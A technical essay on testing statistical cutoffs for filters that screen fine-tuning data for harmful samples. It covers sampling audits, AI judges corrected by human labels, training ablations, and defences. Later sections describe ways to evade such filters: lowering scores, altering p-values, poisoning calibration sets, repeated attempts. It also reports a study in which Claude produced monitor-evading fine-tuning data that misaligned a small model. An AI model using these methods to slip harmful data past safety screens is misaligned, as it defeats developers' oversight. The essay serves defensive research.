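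Review has the lowest cost in the table only because the table assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. With these costs, perfect review is the best choice for any sample whose probability of harm is between 1% and 80%. If reviewers approve half of the harmful samples because the text looks innocent, that range shrinks to between 2% and about 7%.

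## Checking the flags when no true labels exist

Reviewers can approve harmful samples because the text looks innocent. Their verdicts are usually the only labels a developer has, so the developer can't directly count how many flags are wrong or how many harmful samples got through.

Finding a sample's true label by training the model with and without it is possible in principle but impractical, because the effect of one sample is small compared with the random variation between training runs. Suppose that each of the 100 harmful samples in the running example raises the attack success rate (ASR) by half a point, and that ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Measuring one sample's effect to within half a point would take about 36 runs without that sample, so labelling all 10,000 samples would take about 360,000 runs.

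Developers have to settle for indirect checks, and each one tests a different promise.

| Check | What it estimates | Promise it can test |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading random samples** | Share of flags that are wrong; number of misses | A limit on the FDR or the miss rate; an estimated probability of harm |
| **Planting harmful samples** | Miss rate for harm like the plants | A limit on the miss rate |
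| **AI judge, corrected by people** | The same shares as reading | The same limits as reading |
| **Training without the flagged samples** | Effect of the flagged samples on the model | A cutoff tuned on the trained model |
| **Filtering clean data** | False positive rate | A limit on the false positive rate |

A provider that accepts or rejects whole files can adapt most of these checks. For example, it can submit files it knows are clean and count how many are rejected.

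### Reading a random sample

Checking the flags is fairly easy. In the running example, a cutoff of 2.33 flags 174 samples, and 57% of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen flags could estimate that share to within about 12 percentage points. The reviewer can also use these readings to check estimated probabilities of harm. If a two-groups model gives the 50 flags an average probability of 43%, about 43% of them should be harmful.

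Misses are much harder to measure, because 25 harmful samples are hidden among 9,826 unflagged ones. A reviewer who draws 300 of those at random will find no harmful sample 47% of the time. Finding none is also weak evidence. If $N_0$ samples are unflagged and a reviewer finds nothing harmful in $n$ independent draws, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the number of misses is at most

$$N_0\,(1-\alpha^{1/n}).$$

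For 300 draws and 95% confidence, this is about 98, or 96 if no sample is drawn twice. Even if reviewers had correctly confirmed all 75 harmful samples among the flags, the developer could conclude only that the filter catches at least 43% of the harmful samples.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that developers can't avoid this work by reading more flags. Two datasets can have the same flagged samples even if every unflagged sample is clean in one and harmful in the other. A reviewer who reads only flags can't tell them apart, so any limit on misses that is valid for both has to allow for all 9,826 unflagged samples being harmful.

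They also prove that ruling out $m$ misses takes on the order of $N_0/m$ labels from the unflagged samples, however the reviewer picks them. At the cutoff of 1.36, which should miss five harmful samples, the reviewer could rule out six or more misses only by reading about 3,550 of the 9,037 unflagged samples and finding nothing harmful. But if five harmful samples are among the 9,037, the reviewer would probably find one or two.

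Complaints and chance discoveries don't help much either. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, shows that confirmed reports of missed violations give only an upper limit on recall. If a filter caught 75 harmful samples and someone happens to find ten more below the cutoff, its recall is at most 75 out of 85, or 88%, but could be far lower.

### Reading more samples near the cutoff

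A reviewer can get a better estimate from the same 300 readings by reading more samples from the score range where misses are most likely. In the running example, 831 unflagged samples score between 1.33 and 2.33, and they include about 20 of the 25 misses. If the reviewer reads 120 of these and 180 of the 8,995 lower-scoring samples, each miss found in the upper group counts as about 7 in the estimate, and each one found in the lower group counts as 50. The chance of finding no misses falls from 47% to about 5%, and the typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from 29 to 19.

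Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a version of this idea that divides the data into groups and favours suspicious items within each group. On handwritten digits, where the classifier they were checking got 1% of images wrong, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. The gain was much smaller when errors were common. On a set of breast cancer cases, weighting by a poorly matched score without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling.

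A fine-tuning filter's score could easily be poorly matched to the harmful samples it misses, because it may not measure their kind of harm. If all 25 misses scored below 1.33, the typical error would be 35 for the split of 120 and 180, compared with 29 for random reading. The split also weakens the guarantee, even if the score is well matched. If the reviewer finds no harmful samples, the limit on misses is about 150 instead of 98, because the reviewer has read fewer low-scoring samples. Reading near the cutoff therefore suits a developer who trusts the score and wants an estimate, while random reading is better for someone who doubts the score.

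All of these figures assume that the reviewer recognises harm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a limit on misses for imperfect reviewers, but the developer must know the minimum share of harmful samples that they catch. If that share is half, the limit rises from 98 to about 195. Reviewers might catch almost none of the samples that resemble the lists that damaged Llama-2, and then no amount of reading would give a useful limit.

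### Planting harmful samples

A developer can estimate a filter's recall without searching for rare misses by mixing in samples already known to be harmful and counting how many the filter flags. With 50 planted samples and a true recall of 75%, the estimate will usually be within 12 percentage points. A developer who instead read unflagged samples at random would need to read about 2,700 to get an equally precise estimate. The developer can also train a copy of the model on the planted samples to check that they are harmful, rather than relying on how they look to a reader.

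The developer has to remove the planted samples before the real training run, and they must not influence the cutoff. Adding 50 harmful samples would change the cutoff under both BH and fixed-share rules, so the developer should set the cutoff before adding them. A scorer that learns from the dataset, as SAFT does, has to learn from the planted samples too, or their scores won't be comparable with the rest. In that case, the developer should plant only a few at a time.

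The main weakness of planted examples is that the result applies only to similar kinds of harm. A filter that catches every planted toxic conversation may miss every identity-shift sample. Planting several kinds of harm helps, but splitting 50 examples among five kinds leaves ten of each, so the margin of error for each kind is about 27 percentage points.

Artificial errors also tend to be easier to detect than natural ones. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared more than 20 ways of finding wrongly labelled training data. Each detector flagged as many samples as there were wrong labels, and the researchers measured the share of wrong labels it missed. The most consistent detector averages a model's predictions during training and flags images for which another label looks much more likely than the given one.

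| Images | Source of the wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | Random changes | 20% | 7.2% |
| **CIFAR-10** | Random changes | 50% | 5.7% |
| **CIFAR-10** | Human mistakes | 9% | 23.4% |
| **CIFAR-10** | Human mistakes | 40% | 12.6% |
| **Clothing1M** | Real-world errors | 38% | 28.4% |
| **Food-101N** | Real-world errors | 19% | 35.1% |

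The four CIFAR-10 rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same images and the same type of network. They still differ in the share of wrong labels, and rarer errors are harder to find. But the detector missed over twice as many human mistakes at a 40% error rate as random changes at a 50% error rate, and the difference in error rates alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Artificial errors can also favour the wrong detector. When Pickler and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the method CTRL-CPD did best, missing 5.3% of the errors. On Food-101N it missed 45%, compared with 33% for the best method there. Similarly, the classifier that ranked first on synthetic documents made Anthropic's weapons filter worse. Wrong labels are simpler than harmful samples, so the label-error benchmark is only indirect evidence about safety filters. Still, a recall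 of 75% on planted samples is best read as optimistic.

### How well AI judges agree with people

Reading thousands of samples is slow, so developers often use a language model to judge them. Raw agreement with people is a poor measure of such a judge when harm is rare. In the running example, a judge that labelled every sample clean would be right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and human experts agreed on 78% to 87% of counselling replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

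Other studies found closer agreement on whether text is harmful. Kappa was 0.64 in *IndicSafe* (2026), which used 3,000 model outputs in South Asian languages. It was between 0.71 and 0.74 in *Chain of Risk* (2026), where the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. *ExpGuard* (2026) compared a group of AI judges with financial experts and found a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. These studies mostly tested judges on material for evaluating models, so they don't show how well the same judges would do on a customer's training file.

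There is less evidence about training data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.77, on a similar scale, but between two experts who labelled web pages for harm, not between a model and a person. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini with two people on whether lines of web text were clean, and found kappas of 0.78 and 0.67. "Clean" mostly meant free of spam and clutter, and the two people were assessing labels the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

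AI judges can also disagree widely with each other. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labelled a set of model responses for training a safety classifier, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.23. It rose to 0.81 after the researchers discarded every response that one to four judges had voted "harmful". Discarding these responses may be a sensible way to get clean training labels, but the higher figure doesn't measure agreement on the difficult samples, which a developer most needs to check.

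No published study appears to have measured how often AI judges and people agree on fine-tuning samples that look harmless but make a model less safe. High agreement wouldn't show that such samples are safe, because both would presumably call a list of unit conversions clean even if training on it made the model less safe.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

For harm that people can see, a small set of human labels can remove a judge's average error. The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. The judge labels $N$ samples, and both the judge and people label another $m$ drawn at random from the same data. Let $J_N$ be the share of the $N$ samples that the judge calls harmful. Among the other $m$, let $J_m$ be the share that the judge calls harmful and $H_m$ the share that people do. The estimated share of harmful samples is

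$$\hat\theta = J_N - (J_m - H_m).$$

The term in brackets estimates how much the judge overstates the harmful share, so subtracting it gives the correct share on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

Suppose a provider has a million samples with the same score distribution as the running example, so 17,400 are flagged. The judge labels 40% of the flagged samples harmful. People review 300 of them and label 129 (43%) harmful, while the judge labels 120 (40%) of the same 300 harmful. The judge therefore understates the harmful share by 3 percentage points. Adding this to its overall figure of 40% gives a corrected estimate that 43% of the flags are harmful and 57% are wrong.

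How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate. If $p$ is the share of samples that the judge calls harmful, $\theta$ the true share and $d$ the share on which judge and people disagree, it equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m}.$$

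An estimate from human labels alone has a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)/m$. When $N$ is large, the judge therefore helps only if $d$ is less than roughly $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is about 25% for the flags. If the judge catches 80% of the harmful flags and wrongly marks 10% of the clean ones as harmful, its labels differ from the human labels on 14% of flags. The typical error then falls from 2.9 points to 2.2, as if people had labelled 500 flags instead of 300.

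For misses, the limit is only about 0.25%, because almost every unflagged sample is clean. Suppose the judge still catches 80% of harmful samples and mislabels only 2% of clean ones as harmful. It would label 216 of the 9,826 unflagged samples in the running example harmful, although only 25 are. Correcting this count with 300 human labels removes the bias, but the typical error is about 80 samples, compared with 29 for the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives an unhelpful judge less weight, but this reduces the error to about 28 at best. People would do better to read all 216 samples the judge labeled harmful, because about 20 of the 25 misses are among them.

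PPI can also do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels for its software. That is far too few to estimate misses, since 15 random unflagged samples in the running example would include no harmful samples 96% of the time.

The human labels have to come from the data under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined an older correction that uses the judge's estimated error rates, which can in principle be reused on other data. Reusing them across two models' answers to biology questions gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better, because the judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. The same could happen to a provider that corrects its judge on one customer's file and then uses it on another's.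 Changing the prompt also matters. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples that mostly carry one verdict can push a judge towards it.

### Training without the flagged samples

Only a training experiment can test for harm that neither people nor AI judges can detect. The developer trains one model on all the data, one without the 174 flagged samples, and one without 174 samples chosen at random. If the flags are useful, the second model should be safer than the third. The third model controls for any safety gained just from training on less data.

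This measures the combined effect of the flagged samples, so it can't show how many flags are wrong. The filter in the running example might pass easily, even though 99 of its 174 flags are on clean samples. To test the cutoff rather than the scorer, the developer can put back only the 111 samples that score between 2.33 and 3 (86 clean and 25 harmful). If the model trained with them is just as safe, a cutoff of 3 would have been enough for this model and this dataset.

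A failed test doesn't prove that the flags are wrong, because the harmful samples the filter missed may be enough on their own to make the model unsafe. This happened when GradShield's first search left the attack success rate at 95% on heavily poisoned data. The developer can avoid this problem by adding the flagged samples to data known to be safe and comparing the result with that of adding the same number of unflagged samples.

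The other difficulty is that ASR varies between training runs. If its standard deviation is 1.5 points, the experiment can detect a difference of about 2 points with five runs of each kind. He and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 17 points on small selections from Dolly. With that much variation, five runs of each kind can detect only a difference of about 21 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take around 640 runs of each kind.

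### Filtering data that is known to be clean

When a filter runs on clean data, every flag is a false positive, so the share of samples flagged estimates the false positive rate. With 1,000 clean samples and a true rate of 1%, the estimate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. Developers can use this estimate to directly test a conformal limit on false positives. They can also use clean data to test BH with a 10% target. If they use a new calibration set each time, BH should flag nothing in at least nine out of ten clean datasets.

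The developer can check whether a dataset is clean in effect by training on all of it and testing whether the model stays safe. One set of runs covers thousands of samples, but it could miss a few weakly harmful ones. Some contamination is tolerable here because it makes the filter look worse than it is. If 1% of the "clean" data were harmful, the measured rate in the running example would be 1.7% instead of 1%.

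However, the result may not apply to other data. GradSentry, for example, had a much higher false positive rate on WebQA. This check also can't detect misses, so a filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

### Why the data that set the cutoff can't also check it

Suppose a developer reads 300 unflagged samples, finds a harmful one that scores 2.1, and lowers the cutoff to 2.1 so that the filter flags it. The 300 samples now contain no misses, but only because the developer moved the cutoff to catch the one they found. This would happen however many harmful samples remained unflagged, so the developer can't use these 300 to claim that at most 98 remain.

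Conformal calibration has the same problem in a simpler form. With 1,000 calibration samples and a 1% limit on the false positive rate, exactly nine samples score above the cutoff if there are no ties. Checking the rate on the same 1,000 samples therefore always gives 0.9%, even when the actual rate on new data is 1.6%.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, point out that ordinary tuning methods don't account for the chance that a setting did well only by luck on the sample used to choose it. The simplest remedy is to check the chosen cutoff on new labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that if the cutoff fails and the developer redesigns the filter, the next check needs another set of new labels, because even just knowing about the failure influenced the new design.

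A developer can use the same labels to choose and check a cutoff only by planning for it. In learn-then-test, the approach Farzaneh and Simeone recommend, the developer lists the candidate cutoffs in advance and tests each one against the required limit, adjusting the confidence level for the number of tests. With ten candidates and 300 readings for each, every test needs 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. At that level, if the 300 readings turn up no misses, the developer can rule out only totals of about 172 misses or more. The developer can keep each test at 95% by fixing the order in advance, starting with the lowest cutoff and stopping at the first failure.

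*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a filter that searches documents for whatever a user describes. A small model reads short extracts and then, if it isn't confident enough, the whole document. If it still isn't confident enough, the filter passes the document to GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model. Two cutoffs set how confident the small model must be. The researchers fix up to 2,048 pairs of cutoffs before looking at any labels, then have GPT-5.5 label a random sample. They test the pairs from strict to lenient in up to 32 separate sequences that share a 5% risk of error, and use the cheapest pair that passes. With 95% probability, the filter should agree with GPT-5.5 on at least 90% of documents.

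The experiment was repeated 20 times in each of 13 settings. The filter missed the 90% target in only 9 of the 260 trials (3.5%), but six of those failures came from one setting, giving it a failure rate of 30%. If that setting's true failure rate were 5%, six or more failures in 20 trials would happen about once in 3,000 tries. The paper says that these results do not establish that the guarantee works in practice, and that the run logs still need checking.

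Even if the guarantee holds, it only covers agreement with GPT-5.5. To get a guarantee about agreement with the true labels, a developer would have to know how often GPT-5.5 is wrong and subtract that rate from the 90%. For a safety filter, keeping a sample would count as correct even if the text contained harm that GPT-5.5 can't detect.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong target when harm is rare. In the setting with six failures, the filter looked for conversations that ended in a cancellation. Its average accuracy was 90.7%, but it scored only 0.59 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight.

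## What happens to the cutoff when harmful data is written to evade it

Even if a developer checks a cutoff against fresh labels and finds that it works on current data, it may fail once someone starts writing harmful samples to score below it. That person might be a customer who wants a model without safeguards or a stranger who contributes to a public dataset.

Suppose such an author lowers the mean score of the 100 harmful samples in the running example from 3 to 1, but the samples still do as much damage and the clean samples stay the same. In the table, BH and the 20% rule set new cutoffs based on the new scores, while the other methods keep their old ones.

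| How the developer sets the cutoff | Original cutoff | Harmful samples flagged, mean of 3 | Harmful samples flagged, mean of 1 | Clean samples flagged, mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH with a 10% target | 3.35 | 36 | Almost none | Almost none |
| False positive rate of 1% | 2.33 | 75 | 9 | 99 |
| Misses 20 times as costly | 2.03 | 83 | 15 | 208 |
| Miss rate of 5% | 1.36 | 95 | 36 | 868 |
| Removing the top 20% | 0.87 | 98 | 56 | 1,944 |

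About 85% of the time, BH now flags nothing, even if the developer knows the clean distribution exactly. The 20% rule holds up best, but only because it removes a fifth of the data regardless of the scores.

Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the score now separates harmful samples from clean ones much less well. Its AUC has fallen from 98% to 76%. To catch 95 harmful samples again, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to about −0.65, which flags 7,330 of the 9,900 clean samples. Choosing the cutoff to minimize weighted errors does no better. If a miss counts 20 times as much as a wrong removal, the weighted total rises from 542 to about 1,906, and a developer who knew the new distribution exactly could reduce it only to 1,905. With no filter at all, the total would be 2,000.

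### Which guarantees still hold

A conformal limit on false positives depends only on how new clean samples compare with old clean samples. Someone trying to evade the filter therefore can't invalidate the limit by rewriting harmful samples, and a filter set to flag 1% of clean data still flags 1%.

A limit on the miss rate relies on new harmful samples resembling the old ones used for calibration, and samples written to evade the cutoff do not. A developer who calibrated for a 5% miss rate now misses 64% of harmful samples. The general bound for mismatched data, $\alpha + \varepsilon$, still holds, but here it comes to 73%.

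This is unfortunate for safety, because the guarantee meant to protect the model fails while the one that protects honest customers from having their data wrongly removed still holds.

The limit on the FDR also holds, because the proof for BH assumes nothing about how harmful samples score. But the limit is of little use here, since a filter that flags nothing also meets it.

Estimated probabilities of harm become wrong without any visible sign. A developer who still uses the old curve for harmful samples would estimate that a sample scoring 1 has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is 1.6%. Refitting the two-groups model doesn't help, because the two groups' scores now overlap too much to separate. When the harmful samples have a mean score of 3, they stretch the upper tail and give the scores as a whole a skewness of about 0.23, compared with 0 for a single bell curve.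 When their mean is 1, the skewness is about 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 that chance alone typically produces in a dataset of this size. One curve then fits as well as two, so a method that penalises extra parameters will choose one.

RoboDrop's rule would then keep everything. GradShield's fallback cutoff, the mean plus two standard deviations, would catch about 15 of the harmful samples. Even a developer who knew the exact shape of both curves could estimate the 1% base rate only to within about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points before.

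Tuning the cutoff by testing the trained model works better against data written to evade the filter. The 91 harmful samples that pass a cutoff of 2.33 should make the model fail its safety test, if the test elicits the kind of harm they cause. The developer would then try lower cutoffs, find that each one either leaves the model unsafe or removes too much data, and reject the dataset. Rejection is acceptable for a provider with a suspicious file, but a serious loss for a developer who needs the data.

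### Altered scores and the false discovery rate

The guarantees for clean data assume that nobody tampers with the clean samples. An attacker might do so to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms or to discredit the filter. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, studied how much damage a few altered p-values can do to BH. They assumed an attacker who sees all the p-values, knows which belong to clean samples, and knows the target false discovery rate.

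One of their tests used real credit card transactions. They trained an outlier detector on about 142,000 genuine transactions, calibrated it on about as many others, and ran BH with a 10% target on sets of 1,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Each row of the table is an average over 100 repetitions.

| p-values altered, out of 1,000 | Wrong flags before | Wrong flags after | Total flags before | Total flags after |
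|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 8% | 17% | 49 | 57 |
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 56 | 73 |
| 20 | 9% | 31% | 58 | 89 |

The damage is far greater when harmful and clean scores are close together. In simulations with 100 true cases among 1,000 and the same target, altering a single p-value raised the FDR to 14% when the true cases scored two standard deviations higher on average, to 75% when they scored one higher, and to 99% when there was no gap. BH normally flags very little in the last two settings, so one or two wrong flags can make up most of the list.

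BH is less fragile in the original running example. By the same reasoning, moving ten clean samples to the top of the ranking there would raise the share of wrong flags from 10% to about 28%. But an author who has already lowered the harmful scores to a mean of 1 has also made BH most vulnerable to this tampering. A team that reports an FDR of 10% should therefore say that the figure assumes nobody tampered with the clean samples.

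The attacker in these tests is unusually powerful, since few customers could see every p-value. But Chen, Szechtman and Seri argue that when most cases are clean, an attacker who can't tell clean cases from true ones would do almost as well, because a case picked at random is probably clean.

### Planted samples in the calibration set

An attacker who can add samples to the calibration set can do more than one who can only add them to the dataset under test. The direction of the effect depends on how the planted samples score. Bashari and colleagues prove a bound implying that low-scoring planted samples have little effect on the false positive rate. With ten of them in a calibration set of 1,000, the rate under a 1% limit could rise to at most 1.01%.

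Planting high-scoring samples in the calibration set can disable the filter, though the limit on false positives still holds. If ten planted samples score above everything else in a calibration set of 1,000, no sample that scores below them can get a p-value of 1% or less, so a 1% cutoff won't flag it. A provider should therefore never calibrate on data to which customers can add unchecked samples.

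Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, offer a provable defence for image classification. In this setting, a conformal method gives each image a set of possible labels that includes the true one with, say, 90% probability. They split the calibration data into separate parts, build a label set from each part, and keep only the labels that appear in enough of the sets. They assign each image to a part according to its content, so a planted image can affect only one part and therefore only one label set.

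In one experiment with 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts, over 93% of the prediction sets were certified against losing any label to four poisoned images, and over 87% against gaining one from as many as 15. The sets stayed small and still contained the true label 90.2% of the time.

A data filter could use the same idea by setting a separate cutoff on each part of the clean data and flagging a sample only when it crosses enough of the cutoffs. This would require more clean data, because each part must be large enough to support the limit on its own. A 1% limit requires at least 99 clean samples per part, or 2,178 for 22 parts.

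Poisoned training data is harder to defend against, because it can change the scorer as well as the cutoff. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and counted their votes. With four poisoned training images, they could guarantee only that over 34% of the sets would keep all their labels. With three poisoned images in the training data and three in the calibration data, the figure was over 31%. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real attack might do much less damage. A scorer that learns from the customer's own file, as SAFT does, can be poisoned in this way.

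Both certificates limit what an author can do by tampering with the data used to set up the filter. They don't limit what an author can do by writing new samples that score low, so neither covers the shift from 3 to 1 in the running example.

### Repeated attempts against a fixed screen

In an Anthropic study, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude for fine-tuning data that would pass a safety monitor but misalign a small research model. They let Claude practise against the monitor, which resembled those Anthropic uses in production, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

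Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the game as deliberately one-sided. An outside author would not normally have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic uses it as only one of several defences. The result shows that such data exists and that a patient search can find it, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an outsider with a few tries would succeed.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a filter with a low miss rate. If a filter misses 5% of harmful samples and an author's attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 50% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts are not independent. The chance will rise faster than this for an author who learns from each verdict, while an author who keeps submitting near-copies of the same sample may never get through.

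If the score and the cutoff are both fixed, a sample that passed once will pass every time. If someone writing harmful data submits only samples that have already passed, the filter will miss all of them, whatever miss rate the developer calibrated for. A larger calibration set can't fix this, because the calibration samples were not selected for passing and so are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

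### Calibrating for lower scores in advance

A developer who expects evasion can calibrate the cutoff on harmful samples that imitate it. Li (2026) tested this approach in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, using language models that label network traffic as normal or as some type of attack. A conformal cutoff set on unaltered traffic lost its guarantee once attackers changed the features they control, such as the number of packets they send. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes restored the guarantee.

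Matched calibration depends on guessing the attacker's method. Even with it, the share of label sets that contained the true label fell by up to 19 percentage points when attackers could query the model's actual score and adjust their traffic in response.

How well a cutoff works also depends on guessing the strength of the evasion correctly. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that calibrating on altered images can keep coverage close to a 90% target, within a band such as 87% to 93%, for a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves that range of strengths upwards but doesn't widen it.

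In the running example, a developer might prepare for a harmful mean of 2. A 5% miss limit would then put the cutoff at about 0.36 and flag 36% of the clean data. If the author still lowered the mean to 1, the filter would miss 26 harmful samples instead of 5. That is much better than missing 64, but the developer has to give up that much clean data before any attack happens.

Other methods set the cutoff for the worst case, using a proven limit on how far an attacker can move a score. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes this approach for attackers who can change an input only within a specified range. The approach is hard to apply to fine-tuning data, because the attacker writes the whole sample and there is no original to measure changes against.

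Li also tested scoring only features that the attacker can't affect, a defence that doesn't require a guess about the attack. None of 180 attacks changed the scorer's inputs, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. Removing only the features that attackers control directly left a gap of 0.5 to 1 point, because other features are computed from them.

A fine-tuning sample has almost no such features, since the customer chooses every word. The nearest equivalents are facts about the source, such as how long the customer has held an account or whether a trusted supplier delivered the data. These facts are useful evidence, but they don't distinguish one sample in a file from another.

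### Hiding or randomising the cutoff

Keeping the score secret makes it harder to practise against. In Li's experiments, attackers who practised on a substitute model barely weakened the guarantee, while those who could query the real score reduced it by up to 19 points. These experiments used network traffic. For text, a substitute might work better if the provider's scorer is a public model such as Llama Guard, and keeping the cutoff secret would then hide very little from attackers.

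Secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers to fix their data. The people who complained on OpenAI's forum could not tell which samples to fix because OpenAI didn't say. Listing the flagged samples helps these customers, but it also helps attackers. One compromise is to give the details only to a human reviewer or to customers whose identity has been verified.

If the cutoff is random, a harmful sample that got past the filter once may be caught the next time. Suppose the provider draws a new cutoff for each sample from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the average cutoff has to be about 2.60, compared with 2.33 for a fixed cutoff. If an author gets 100 harmful samples to score exactly 2.2, the fixed cutoff catches none of them and the random one catches about 21. But randomness helps only against samples that score just below the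 fixed cutoff. The random cutoff catches fewer ordinary harmful samples, 64 out of 100 instead of 75, or 8 instead of 9 when the harmful scores have a mean of 1.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) combines random cutoffs with random checks. For some inputs, chosen at random, the method collects the true label instead of making a decision. It uses these labels to estimate how well every candidate cutoff would have done, then draws the next cutoff at random, favouring the better ones. This keeps the average share of correct label sets close to a chosen level for any sequence of data, even one an adversary picked. The method uses about 460 labels for a sequence of 10,000 samples and about 10,000 labels for a million.

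The guarantee holds only if the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't cover an author who reacts to the filter's earlier decisions. It also applies only to the average over all samples, so a filter could meet a high target while missing every harmful one.

### Limiting attempts

Limiting attempts makes an author less likely to get harmful data past the filter by trying repeatedly. With a miss rate of 5% and independent attempts, an author has a 14% chance of at least one success in three tries, compared with 90% in 45. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, because someone with ten accounts and three tries on each has a 79% chance.

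Repeated rejections can indicate that a customer is submitting harmful data. If a provider wrongly rejects 1% of harmless files at random, only about one honest customer in 9,000 would have three or more rejections in ten files. In practice, wrongful rejections cluster, because a filter that misclassifies a customer's kind of data will do so in every file. A run of rejections is therefore a good reason for a person to review the account, but not enough to justify closing it.

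Neither measure works when the author has a copy of the scorer and can test text on it privately. They also don't help a developer who downloads a public dataset, since its authors may have made all their attempts before the developer saw it.

### Using several unlike scores

An author who lowers one score may leave another unchanged. Suppose the developer adds a second score that separates harmful from clean samples as well as the first, and its errors on harmful samples are independent of the first score's. The developer flags a sample if either score exceeds 2.58. About 0.5% of clean samples exceed that cutoff on each score, so the total false positive rate is at most about 1%, however the two scores are related on clean data.

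| Harmful samples' mean scores | Caught by one score | Caught by either of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on both | 75 | 89 |
| 1 on the first, 3 on the second | 9 | 68 |
| 1 on both | 9 | 11 |

This is the most promising of the responses because it improves the filter even when nobody is trying to evade it, and it keeps the guarantee for clean data. The gain depends on how different the scores are. A content classifier and a gradient score have less in common than two content classifiers that read the same text, which will probably make many of the same mistakes.

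A score that measures a sample's effect on the model is also harder to evade in principle, because if the measurement were perfect, an author could lower the score only by making the sample less harmful. Existing gradient scores are approximations, so authors can still evade them to some extent. And no score for single samples catches harm that arises only from combinations of samples, as with the German number lists.

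### Recalibrating on new cases

A developer who finds harmful samples that passed the filter can use them to set a new cutoff, and nineteen labelled cases are enough to limit misses to 5% again. In the running example, however, the new cutoff would be near −0.65 and would flag three quarters of the clean data. The new cases are more useful for improving the scorer so that it separates the new kind of harm from clean data. The developer can then set a cutoff on the new scores.

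Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar strategy from November 2024, called Rapid Response, for requests that trick a deployed model into giving harmful answers. Perfect robustness is hard, so the strategy uses a few examples of each new class of attack to block it soon after someone detects it. This suits a deployed model, which can refuse the next request. By the time a developer corrects a training filter, the model has already learned from the samples that passed, and the developer may have to train it again.

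The new cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody noticed. An author who learns which samples the developer found will presumably write something different, so a miss limit calibrated on those samples may not hold for later ones.

### Watching for drift in the scores

A provider can also watch for changes in the distribution of scores, which works well when evasive samples have similar scores. In the running example, about 127 clean samples score between 2.00 and 2.33. If all 100 harmful samples also scored in that range, the count would rise to about 227, while chance normally changes it by only about 11.

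When the harmful scores spread out around a mean of 1, the filter flags 108 samples in total. An entirely clean dataset would produce 99 flags, give or take 10, so the total is poor evidence that the data contains harmful samples. A provider with records from before the change would see the flags fall from 174 to 108, but could easily mistake this for an improvement in the data.

Honest customers can cause far larger changes than the attacker does. In an earlier example, a customer whose answers were mostly lists raised clean scores by a point. Such a customer would produce about 900 flags, and a hospital submitting clinical notes for the first time might do the same. The alarm would therefore miss the attacker while going off for a harmless customer.

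*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests whether new inputs come from a source that the calibration data doesn't cover, rather than adjusting a threshold for a known kind of change. A positive result means that the old guarantee may not apply, but it doesn't show whether the new source is hostile, so the provider has to read some of the new samples. If the source isn't hostile, the provider can collect clean examples of the same kind and recalibrate, or reweight the old calibration examples if it knows how the new data differs. It should not recalibrate on the new file itself, which may contain harmful samples.
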